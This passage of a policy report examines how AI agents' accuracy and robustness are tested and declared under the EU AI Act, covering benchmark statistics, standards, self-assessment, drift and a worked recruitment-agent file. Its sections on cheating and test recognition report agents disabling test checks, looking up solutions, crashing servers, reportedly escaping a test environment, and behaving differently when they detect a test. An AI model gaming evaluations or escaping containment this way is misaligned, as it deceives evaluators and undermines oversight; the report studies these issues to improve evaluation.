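The testers recorded how many tokens each successful run had used, then counted how many of those runs would have finished under a lower limit, so they did not need a new experiment for each limit. An assessor can use the same method to check whether a provider stopped its agent too early or gave it a larger token budget than customers will. The method assumes that the agent would work the same way under a lower limit, which may not hold if the agent is told its budget.

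When testers removed the Python tool, the agents ran Python through Bash instead. Their success rates fell only slightly, but on InterCode Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. Robustness tests should therefore measure token use as well as success rates.

The agents were inconsistent across repeated runs. Model E succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks, so its pass^10 was at most 51%. Model F had mixed results on 45 tasks, so its pass^10 was at most 43%.

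Mistakes by the testers caused some of the failures. One task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten runs to fail. Searches of the records found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode runs and 40% of Model F's. The agents might have failed some of these tasks anyway, but nobody could have used the success rates alone to distinguish failures caused by the test environment from those caused by the agents.

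### What the official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The guide covers language models and agents, and according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it has sections on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A second draft, from August 2026, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers agents, among other systems. It helps a provider plan a test but does not set a pass mark.

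The most useful document for someone who has to judge a declared accuracy figure is NIST AI 800-3, which deals with uncertainty. A benchmark score describes how well a system did on certain tasks. A deployer needs to know how well the system would do on other tasks of the same kind, which NIST calls generalised accuracy. To estimate it, NIST uses a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. In its simplest form, for a system's chance p of succeeding at a task,

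log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the task

Suppose the earlier Agents A and B, which both succeed 80% of the time, each attempt 50 randomly chosen tasks ten times. Agent B fails at random, so its 500 runs are independent and the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Agent A always fails the same tasks, so repeating them adds no information. It has only 50 independent results, and its margin is about 11 points. A provider that treated all 500 runs as independent would report 3.5 points for both agents.

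NIST tried its method on 22 language models, using three question-and-answer benchmarks that do not involve agents. The UK institute's HiBayES software, which the testers used for the joint exercise, applies the same kind of statistical model to agent test results.

Singapore has gone further on agents specifically. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for companies that use agents in January 2026 and expanded it in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing four things:

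- whether the agent completes the whole task accurately
- whether it follows company procedures and asks for human approval when required
- whether it calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order
- how it responds to errors and unusual cases

IMDA also wants companies to repeat tests, vary the input slightly, and test groups of agents together. It sets no minimum scores or numbers of runs, but one of its case studies includes a test that an assessor could reuse. The consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited leaked information between departments, using seven user accounts and four areas of the business. The testers logged in with a limited-access account, asked increasingly indirect questions about restricted information, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with an authorised user's. A provider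 could report the share of such attempts that reveal restricted information, for each account and area. If the testers planted recognisable false figures in the data, the provider would not need a model to judge the answers.

In another case, Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application did not need. In the logs, it sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had about the applicant. IMDA gives no failure rate, so the case is more useful as an idea for a test than as evidence about agents.

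Singapore and South Korea have also tested whether agents leak sensitive information during everyday work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, with five kinds of leakage risk. One is failing to recognise that a password is sensitive, and another is sending internal information to an outsider. These tasks resemble companies' use of agents more closely than requests for fake passports do.

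In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, which advises outside evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, check the judge's ratings against people's on a representative sample, and record the model version and settings. It formally excludes agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including academic papers by Rabanser and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues.

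None of this guidance is binding.

| Document | Status | Does it cover agents? | What an assessor could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Yes | Practices for running and reporting a benchmark |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Voluntary | Not tested on them | A margin of error that reflects the number of tasks |
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Voluntary draft | Yes | A procedure for designing an assessment |
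| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Yes, only agents | The leak test by account and business area |
| The network's best practice | Voluntary | Formally no | Rules for logs, judges and separate test data |

Voluntary guidance can still affect sales. CAISI has an agreement with the US government's purchasing agency to support evaluation during federal procurement, so a supplier might in practice have to meet CAISI's standards. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, but it applies to model developers who sign it, not to agent providers.

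### Agents that cheat

All these methods assume that a high score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. But an agent with internet access may find the answers online, and one that can run code may interfere with the grader. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester has implemented it. Their definition does not require an intent to deceive.

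CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. The table shows the minimum share of runs in which an agent succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
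| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are percentages of all runs, so cheating can account for a much larger share of successful runs. If an agent succeeded in 20% of its runs and 4.8% of all runs were successful cheats, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false. Its provider should then declare a success rate of about 15%, not 20%.

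A test environment can also fail to contain the agents in it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Poor isolation can undermine both the score of a single run and metrics such as pass^k, which require independent runs. If agents can exchange information, 1,000 runs may amount to far fewer independent tests, and one agent's discovery of a loophole can raise the scores of all the others. Testers therefore have to isolate runs from one another as well as from the internet, and check that the isolation works.

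### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. The usual worry is that it will behave better than it would with real customers, but in the joint exercise an agent may have behaved worse. When told to invent a false identity and apply for a US social security number, it did so, described the task as a simulation, and warned that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real.

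The testers found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B in English. Unrealistic tools caused some of them, such as a simulated GitHub search that did not accept GitHub's normal commands. More realistic tools would remove some of these clues. Counting the runs in which an agent mentions a test gives a minimum. The international network warns that an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this.

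### What evaluators can do about it

The first defence against cheating is to read the trajectories. A small sample can miss rare behaviour, as CAISI points out. If agents cheat in 0.3% of runs, a person who reads 100 randomly chosen trajectories has a 74% chance of finding no cheating. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, they would need to read about 1,000. CAISI therefore recommends AI tools that search all the trajectories, and the international network wants evaluators to check such tools against human labels. The tools sometimes flag honest runs and sometimes miss cheating, and they may miss a trick that nobody has described to them, so CAISI presents its own rates as lower bounds.

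The second defence is to use tasks the agent has not seen. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot access, though PYMNTS reports that it will begin with models that process images and text, not agents. A provider can also keep its own tasks secret. The network suggests, only as a rule of thumb, using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the system, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. With 50 tasks, this would leave 10 to 15 for the declared figure, so one task would change the score by 7 to 10 percentage points. For an accuracy declaration, the provider should make the final set much larger.

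Keeping tasks secret stops an agent from looking up the answers, but testers also have to close loopholes in the grader and the environment to prevent it from disabling a check or crashing a server. Closing these loopholes can change the test. The network recommends turning off internet access where a task does not need it, but in the joint exercise, agents tried and failed to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest InterCode tasks. Some may have been looking for solutions, while others may have needed a legitimate file or program. Testers have to read the trajectories to find out which, and should provide any necessary files locally.

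The third defence is to compare test results with records from real use. Suppose an agent asks for approval before 99% of purchases in a test but before only 90% of those in the shop's records. Either it recognised the test or the test left out situations that matter, and in both cases the provider should not declare 99%. The comparison works best when the test and the live system record the same events. NIST researchers are developing automatic checks that run inside an agent's normal work and save results in a machine-readable format.

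These records come too late for a provider's first declaration unless the provider releases the agent in stages. Singapore's government technology agency did this with programming agents in October 2025. It began with its own employees, on less critical systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools through a common protocol. It extended access to other agencies only after learning from the first stage. A provider could also stage the release of a high-risk agent by first having it make recommendations that do not affect anyone and comparing them with what staff decide. This would reveal many errors in ordinary cases, but little about how the agent behaves once its actions have real consequences.

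## European standards and the assessment of conformity

A good result in a government test exercise gives an agent no legal status in the EU. For most high-risk agents, the provider itself decides whether the agent is accurate and robust enough, records its reasons in a technical file and puts the agent on the market, though a public authority can examine that decision later. European standards are meant to give providers and authorities common criteria, but the standards on accuracy and robustness were still unfinished in December 2026.

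### From Article 15 to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally contained only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission describes how a standard gains legal effect:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards for the requirements in a law. It did this for the AI Act in 2023 and replaced the request in 2025.
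2. A committee of experts drafts the standards. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
3. The European Commission checks whether each finished standard fits the law and the request.
4. If it does, the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This step is known as citation.
5. A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start from the assumption that its system meets the law.

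Standards that go through this procedure are called harmonised standards. The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its 2025 request. Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but a provider that relies on its own methods has to defend each choice. If a provider has followed a cited standard, an authority that doubts the agent's conformity has to show what is wrong with the agent.

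The committee, JTC 21, has a lot of influence over what "accurate" means in practice. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers, who advise on the law but cannot vote or draft. The Commission does not believe it may interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard fits the law. If the committee measured an agent's accuracy only by its average success rate, the Commission would have to argue that this falls short of the AI Act to refuse citation, for example because Article 15 requires consistent performance. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

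### The standards in December 2026

The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company follows when it develops and maintains its systems. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in July 2026 (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, after Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it. The standard gives no presumption of conformity for accuracy or robustness, so a provider can follow it fully and still sell an agent that fails half its tasks.

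Accuracy and robustness originally shared one draft, prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft), but are now separate parts of the same series. Work on Part 4, on accuracy, began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. DIN's page for Part 5, on robustness, gives the same date. Neither page gives a stage or an expected publication date.

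| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project since August 2026, no public date |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project since August 2026, no public date |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, not yet published |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Sent out for public comment in March 2026, publication forecast for March 2027 |
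| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing | Draft in January 2026 |

The public descriptions of the accuracy standard are short. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists its contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. According to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the Serbian standards body, the old joint draft was also to include a method for adapting the general requirements to particular fields and applications. The summary of Part 4 does not mention such a method, though the committee may still include one. Leaving it out would affect agent providers more than most.

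The work is well behind schedule. A presentation published by the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have them available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a draft can skip the final vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry, the public comment stage. Experts would then address the comments in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A serious flaw found in an accuracy test during the enquiry might also be corrected only after providers have begun to use the test.

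The enquiry on EN 18286 ended in January 2026, and the standard was cited nine months later. At that pace, the enquiries on Parts 4 and 5 would have to end by about March 2027 for those parts to be cited before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027. If the standards come too late, Article 41 of the Act allows the European Commission to adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption.

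In the vision draft, CEN-CENELEC defines about 40 metrics, matches them to tasks such as finding objects in a picture, and specifies what a tester must report so that others can reproduce the result. CEN-CENELEC cautions that the metrics measure performance at one point in time and do not guarantee stable performance in every setting. Such a standard can cover only a component of an agent. The provider of the housing agent could use the vision standard to test how well the agent reads scanned payslips and the language standard to test its letters, but neither would show whether the agent rejects the right households.

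### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for, which clients the consultants represent, and what the committees discuss. In August 2025, the European Commission told the group, in reply to a separate request for documents, that it had none showing the experts' affiliations.

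European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. She publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

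Affiliations matter because technical choices can favour particular products. A company whose agent does well on average but is inconsistent would benefit from a standard that requires only an average score. Outsiders can spot this more easily if they know who proposed the metric. They also need to be able to read the standard, and Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to standards.

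### Who assesses an agent before release

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are organisations that a member state has designated for this work.

| Kind of high-risk agent | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment or public benefits | The provider |
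| Biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise an outside body |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The housing agent's provider would therefore assess its own product. According to Recital 125, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, partly because of the current experience of professional certifiers. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses. Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, and the provider knows the system best, but nobody outside the company has to review the test tasks, grader or passing score before the agent goes into use.

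The missing standards affect these groups differently. A biometrics provider can choose self-assessment only if it has standards or common specifications to apply. Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2026 rules, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. The law is least strict for providers such as the housing agent's, which can assess themselves, with no outside check, even if no standard exists.

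When a notified body assesses a system, it must be competent in the technology. The amended Act gives each body codes for the products and technologies it may assess. One code covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both descriptions. Until someone clarifies this, a manufacturer of a medical agent would be safest with a body that holds both codes and the code for medical devices.

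### The technical file

Whoever carries out the assessment works from the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists its minimum contents, which include:

- the system's version, its intended purpose, and how it interacts with other software
- how the provider developed it, including any models or tools from other companies
- the test procedures, the accuracy and robustness metrics, and dated and signed test reports
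- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for particular groups of people
- an explanation of why the metrics suit this particular system
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- the standards the provider applied, or a description of what it did instead
- the plan for monitoring the system after release

The explanation of the metrics is especially useful for judging an agent, because a provider that reports only an average success rate has to explain why that is enough when users get only one attempt. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, but their agents must still be as accurate.

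When the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, and keeps the file for ten years. The CE mark on a self-assessed agent is the provider's own statement that the agent complies, so a buyer who wants independent evidence has to ask for it.

### What authorities can do afterwards

Once an agent is on sale, market surveillance authorities can demand its technical file and test data. If these are not enough to establish whether the agent complies with the Act, they can ask for the source code. If it does not comply, they can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. They can also act against an agent that complies but still puts people at risk. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits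 for smaller companies.

The European Parliament and Council gave the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and Annex I products. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a similar agent that an unrelated company built on the same model. Two authorities could thus judge almost identical agents, and without a standard they might expect different evidence.

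An authority may also find an agent hard to retest. Two years after release, the supplier may have retired the model that the provider used in its tests. The authority can then examine only the records, and the provider can't show how it arrived at its accuracy figure unless it kept the tasks, the settings and the full trajectories as well as the score.

Courts may have to judge accuracy too. From late 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules make companies strictly liable for defective AI systems. Nannini and colleagues consider a breach of Article 15 strong evidence of a defect. An applicant or customer who suffers harm covered by these rules could therefore use the accuracy declaration against the provider.

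### General standards and tests for each field

Agents do very different jobs, so one general standard is unlikely to cover them all. The Future Society, a policy organisation cited by Nannini and colleagues, expects the planned standards to leave some risks from agents unaddressed. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards' developers have recognised that agents pose distinct problems, and that the draft risk management standard requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. But this requirement does not specify how many test runs are needed or what counts as a failure.

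Tamponi and colleagues propose two layers of standards. The top layer sets common terms and principles. Below it, standards for each field list the disturbances a system is likely to meet, their causes and ways to reduce their effects. Both layers link to a repository of current tests and benchmarks, which the standards bodies maintain and providers can add to. The housing agent shows how the proposal might work for agents, which the paper does not discuss.

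| Layer | Possible contents for the housing agent |
|---|---|
| General standard | The formula for pass^k, a rule that empty replies count as failures, and a rule to restore the database between runs |
| Standard for public benefits | Missing payslips, irregular incomes, and a benefits database that times out |
| Repository | New prompt injection attacks, and known errors in public answer keys |

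The general layer would prevent many of the problems found in agent benchmarks, such as missing runs, unclear formulas and faulty answer keys, which distort results in every field. But a general standard cannot specify which mistakes matter most, because that depends on how the agent is used. A wrong income figure is a nuisance in a travel booking but can leave a family without a home in a housing application.

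The European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements, with additions for individual fields only where strictly necessary. These would be quicker to write, which is important because the committee is already late. Tamponi and colleagues reply that the request for standards calls for a range of technical options that providers can match to a system's purpose. They also argue that standards for individual fields need not contradict one another if they all build on the general standard.

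Their repository could keep up with new attacks much better than a standard that takes years to revise, but it would have less legal weight. They describe the methods that providers contribute as informative, and only cited standards give a presumption of conformity. Providers might also contribute tests that their own products do well on, so someone independent would have to check each test before others relied on it.

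### Whether to fix minimum scores

A minimum score would make an authority's work easier and stop a provider from calling whatever score its agent achieves "appropriate". But a minimum set for agents today could soon be useless. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, while the best models in the October 2026 study scored about 87% on the airline tasks. A minimum of 60% would have been out of reach in 2024 but easy to meet two years later. Errors in the original answer key also kept airline scores below about 70%, so a minimum of 75% would have failed every agent, however good.

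Tamponi and colleagues want limits that depend on the context, with less tolerance where the risks are higher. A general standard could specify a procedure instead of a number, requiring the provider to set its minimum before testing, justify it by the harm a failure would cause, and run enough tests to show that the agent meets it. Some requirements don't need a percentage. For example, a standard could already require that payment software, not the model, enforce spending limits.

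Europe's rules for automated driving work in a similar way. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle has to justify its safety to an approval authority with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The authority assesses the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and has the vehicle tested, and the manufacturer must report on the vehicle's performance in service. The regulation's indicative target is one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so the manufacturer needs other evidence as well. An agent's provider could build its file in the same way. However, an automated vehicle has a defined area of operation, its safety can be compared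 with decades of accident statistics, and an outside authority examines the case before the vehicle goes on the road. No outside authority examines the file of a self-assessed agent, and there may be no reliable figures on how often housing officials make mistakes to compare with the agent's.

### New models, tools and memories

A conformity assessment describes an agent at one moment, but agents change after release. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the Act defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A deployer or another company that makes such a change becomes the provider if the system remains high-risk.

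| Change to the housing agent | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| It uses a tool from the list that the provider tested | No, if the assessment covered this use |
| The provider adds a tool that searches applicants' social media | Probably, because the old tests did not cover the new data and actions |
| The provider switches to a new model | It depends on the plan in the file and the effect on compliance |
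| The city starts using it to investigate fraud | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| Its stored notes gradually change its recommendations | Unclear |

A provider that expects to replace its model can plan for this in the original file. The plan could name the tests a new model must pass, the minimum scores, and the person who approves the switch. Writing only that "the model may change" should not be enough, because Annex IV calls for an explanation of how the provider will keep the system compliant through planned changes. The provider should also compare the two models task by task, because a new model that succeeds on 96% of tasks may still fail on some applications that the old one, with 95%, handled correctly. To control when the switch happens, the provider should use a fixed version of the model that the supplier cannot update unannounced.

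### Drift that nobody can trace

An agent's memory is harder to plan for. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can change in use. First, the agent may adapt in ways the provider foresaw and tested, for example by choosing among documented tools. This is not a substantial modification. Second, training may continue after release and alter the model itself, which may be a substantial modification if the conformity assessment did not anticipate it. Third, the agent may develop new patterns of behaviour through emergent drift, for instance because notes from earlier sessions influence later ones.

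They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They argue that a provider has to show that its agent remains within the limits of the original assessment, which is impossible if the provider cannot detect or describe how the agent's behaviour has changed. A good test result from before release does not help, because it describes how the agent behaved before the drift. They therefore want providers to restrict the list of tools, keep a memory that can be replayed, and automatically compare behaviour with the results of the original assessment.

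The conclusion does not apply to an agent whose provider saves each version of its memory and can reconstruct why a decision changed. Almost any provider can avoid the problem by erasing the memory after each case, but the agent then loses anything useful it has learned.

A provider could also object that every AI system drifts to some extent. The police-report classifier becomes less accurate when people commit new kinds of fraud, and some of its errors never enter the records. If undetected change were enough to break the law, many classifiers would be illegal too. The comparison has limits, because the classifier still gives the same text the same label, so a tester can measure its decline by running it on new reports. An agent with a memory may treat the same application differently in March and in June, and a tester who starts with an empty memory will not see this.

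Limits outside the model are a partial answer. If the software prevents the housing agent from rejecting anyone without human approval, that limit holds however much the agent drifts. The agent could still gradually rank large families lower, and the officials who approve its proposals might not notice. For decisions of this kind, the argument of Nannini and colleagues is convincing, and the provider should either make the drift traceable or remove the agent's memory.

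### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that is part of the technical file. The European Parliament and Council have dropped the idea of a compulsory template for this plan, but the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to Annex III systems.

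Suppose the housing agent failed in 5% of its test runs, and staff now check 200 randomly chosen cases a week. At that rate, they would find about ten failures a week. If the provider investigates whenever they find 17 or more, it will have about one false alarm a year. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, there is a 79% chance that the first week's check will trigger an investigation.

The same check can miss a serious problem in a small group. If self-employed people make up 4% of applicants and the failure rate for them alone rises from 5% to 50%, the overall rate rises only to 6.8%, and the alarm would go off in only about one week in five. But the weekly sample would contain about four failures among its eight or so self-employed applicants, when the provider would normally expect fewer than one. The provider should therefore count failures by group as well as overall, and check more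 cases from small groups.

Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The rule works well for sudden failures that somebody notices. But slow drift may produce no single event to report, and an applicant who falls from 40th to 60th in a ranking will rarely know that anything has gone wrong.

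Reconstructing such a change requires old records. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A mistaken note from January could still influence the housing agent in December, when the log showing where the note came from may already have been deleted. The provider of an agent with a memory should therefore keep the logs for at least as long as the agent keeps its notes, subject to data protection law.

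## A worked compliance file for a recruitment agent

A provider's technical file has to connect the agent's intended purpose to the figures in its instructions for use. This example uses real formulas and cites real research, but the recruitment agent, its provider, its test results and its costs are invented.

The provider states the intended purpose as follows. The agent helps employers fill office jobs. It screens CVs in English or German against written requirements, ranks the applicants, books interviews and drafts rejections, which a recruiter must approve. An employer may use it for up to 50,000 applications a year.

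This use is high-risk under Annex III, even though a recruiter approves every rejection. The European Commission gives the similar example of an employment agency's system that ranks candidates. That system does not qualify for the Act's exemptions because its ranking directly affects whom the agency refers to employers.

### Step 1: Actions, tools and affected people

Nannini and colleagues describe a typical recruitment agent as connected to an applicant database, a calendar, email and an internal HR database. The provider leaves out the HR database because screening does not require it. It also has the agent score each CV in a separate run, so each task covers one application. Ordinary software then ranks the applications by score.

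| Action | Tool | People affected | Worst likely error | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record facts from the CV | Applicant database | The applicant | It overlooks a required qualification. | Yes, until a rejection goes out |
| Score the application | Applicant database | Everyone who applied for the job | It scores a clearly qualified applicant below the interview cut-off. | Not once the employer has filled the job |
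| Book an interview | Calendar | The applicant and the interviewers | It books the wrong time. | Usually, with an apology |
| Draft a rejection | Email drafts | The applicant and anyone the email mentions | It includes another applicant's health details. | Not once the email has gone out |

The file classes two errors as severe: drafting a rejection for someone who clearly meets every written requirement, and putting one applicant's personal data in an email to another. The email software cannot send anything without a recruiter's approval, but a busy recruiter may approve drafts without checking them. The test therefore counts a severe error as soon as the agent writes the draft.

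### Step 2: Metrics for each action and for the whole task

| Part | Metric | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Share of entries that match the CV | Software comparison |
| Written requirements | Qualified applicants excluded and unqualified ones admitted, as separate figures | The vacancy's requirements |
| Score | Share of scores within the range a panel accepts | Three recruiters |
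| Ranking | Kendall's τ between two rankings of the same applications | None needed |
| Interviews | Share with the right people at a free time | Calendar records |
| Rejections | Share that give the true reason and mention nobody else | Human graders |
| Equal treatment | Share of CV pairs, identical except for the name, that get the same result | None needed |
| Whole task | Success rate and pass^5, the chance of five successes in five runs | All the records together |

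A run succeeds only if the facts, the score and the resulting interview or draft are all correct and the agent has changed nothing else. The success rate measures how often the employer gets a correct result, and the separate metrics show where a failure occurred.

### Step 3: The margin of error for 1,000 runs

The provider tests 200 applications for 200 different vacancies, with five runs each. The agent succeeds in 900 of the 1,000 runs, or 90%.

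| Successful runs out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 163 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

If all 1,000 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 1.9 percentage points

But most tasks gave the same result every time, so a fifth run on the same CV adds much less information than a first run on a new one. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, a repeat run is as informative as a run on a new task, and if ρ is 1, it adds nothing. In this test ρ is about 0.6.

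The design effect shows how much the correlation increases the variance. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it comes from survey research, where people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers. With K runs per task,

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4

The design effect of 3.4 increases the margin of error by a factor of √3.4, from 1.86 to about 3.4 percentage points. The 1,000 runs give about as much information as 294 independent runs, and the 95% interval is 86.6% to 93.4%.

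The provider can get the same result without calculating ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the runs for each task and then calculating the standard error from those averages. Here the 200 averages have a standard deviation of 0.246, and 1.96 × 0.246 / √200 is again 3.4 points.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which would give margins of 2.8 to 3.8 points here. A pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, found 0.48. A provider should be careful which formula it copies from Mustahsan and colleagues. Their paper first gives a standard error that treats all runs as independent, which leads to a margin of 1.9 points in this example. It later gives the variance that separates tasks from runs, which leads to 3.4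 points.

The 3.4-point margin is for what NIST calls generalised accuracy, which employers need because they will use the agent on other applications. If the claim covered only these 200 applications, the margin would be about 1.2 points, because only the variation between runs would matter. A margin of 1.9 points is wrong for both claims.

More tasks reduce the margin much faster than more runs do.

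| Test design | Total runs | Margin at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 4.2 points |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 200 tasks, 50 runs each | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1.9 points |

Repeated runs are still needed to show whether the agent is consistent. It gave mixed results on 30 of the 200 tasks, which a single run of each task would not have revealed. A real agent may be less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding agent five times on 32 scenarios, and 16 gave mixed results. The score from a single pass through a benchmark can also mislead. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, and an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

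The 3.4-point margin is also correct only if the 200 tasks are independent. A provider could save work by writing 40 vacancies with five applications each, but an agent that misreads one vacancy may then fail all five. With a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same vacancy, the margin would rise to 4.6 points. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme real example, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results within a rule are so similar that the margin for a model with 75% accuracy grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

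### Step 4: What a clean record says about rare errors

The agent made no severe error in the 1,000 runs. If severe errors occur at rate r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 independent trials, the bound is 0.3%, so the test does not rule out 150 severe errors in 50,000 applications, although the true number may be zero.

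Even 0.3% is too optimistic, because the provider tested only 200 distinct applications. If a severe error depends on something unusual in a CV, five runs on the same ordinary CV are no more likely to reveal it than one. The 200 applications support only a weaker bound of 1.5%, or about 750 cases a year. This bound holds however strongly the runs are correlated, since five runs on an application are at least as likely to reveal an error as one.

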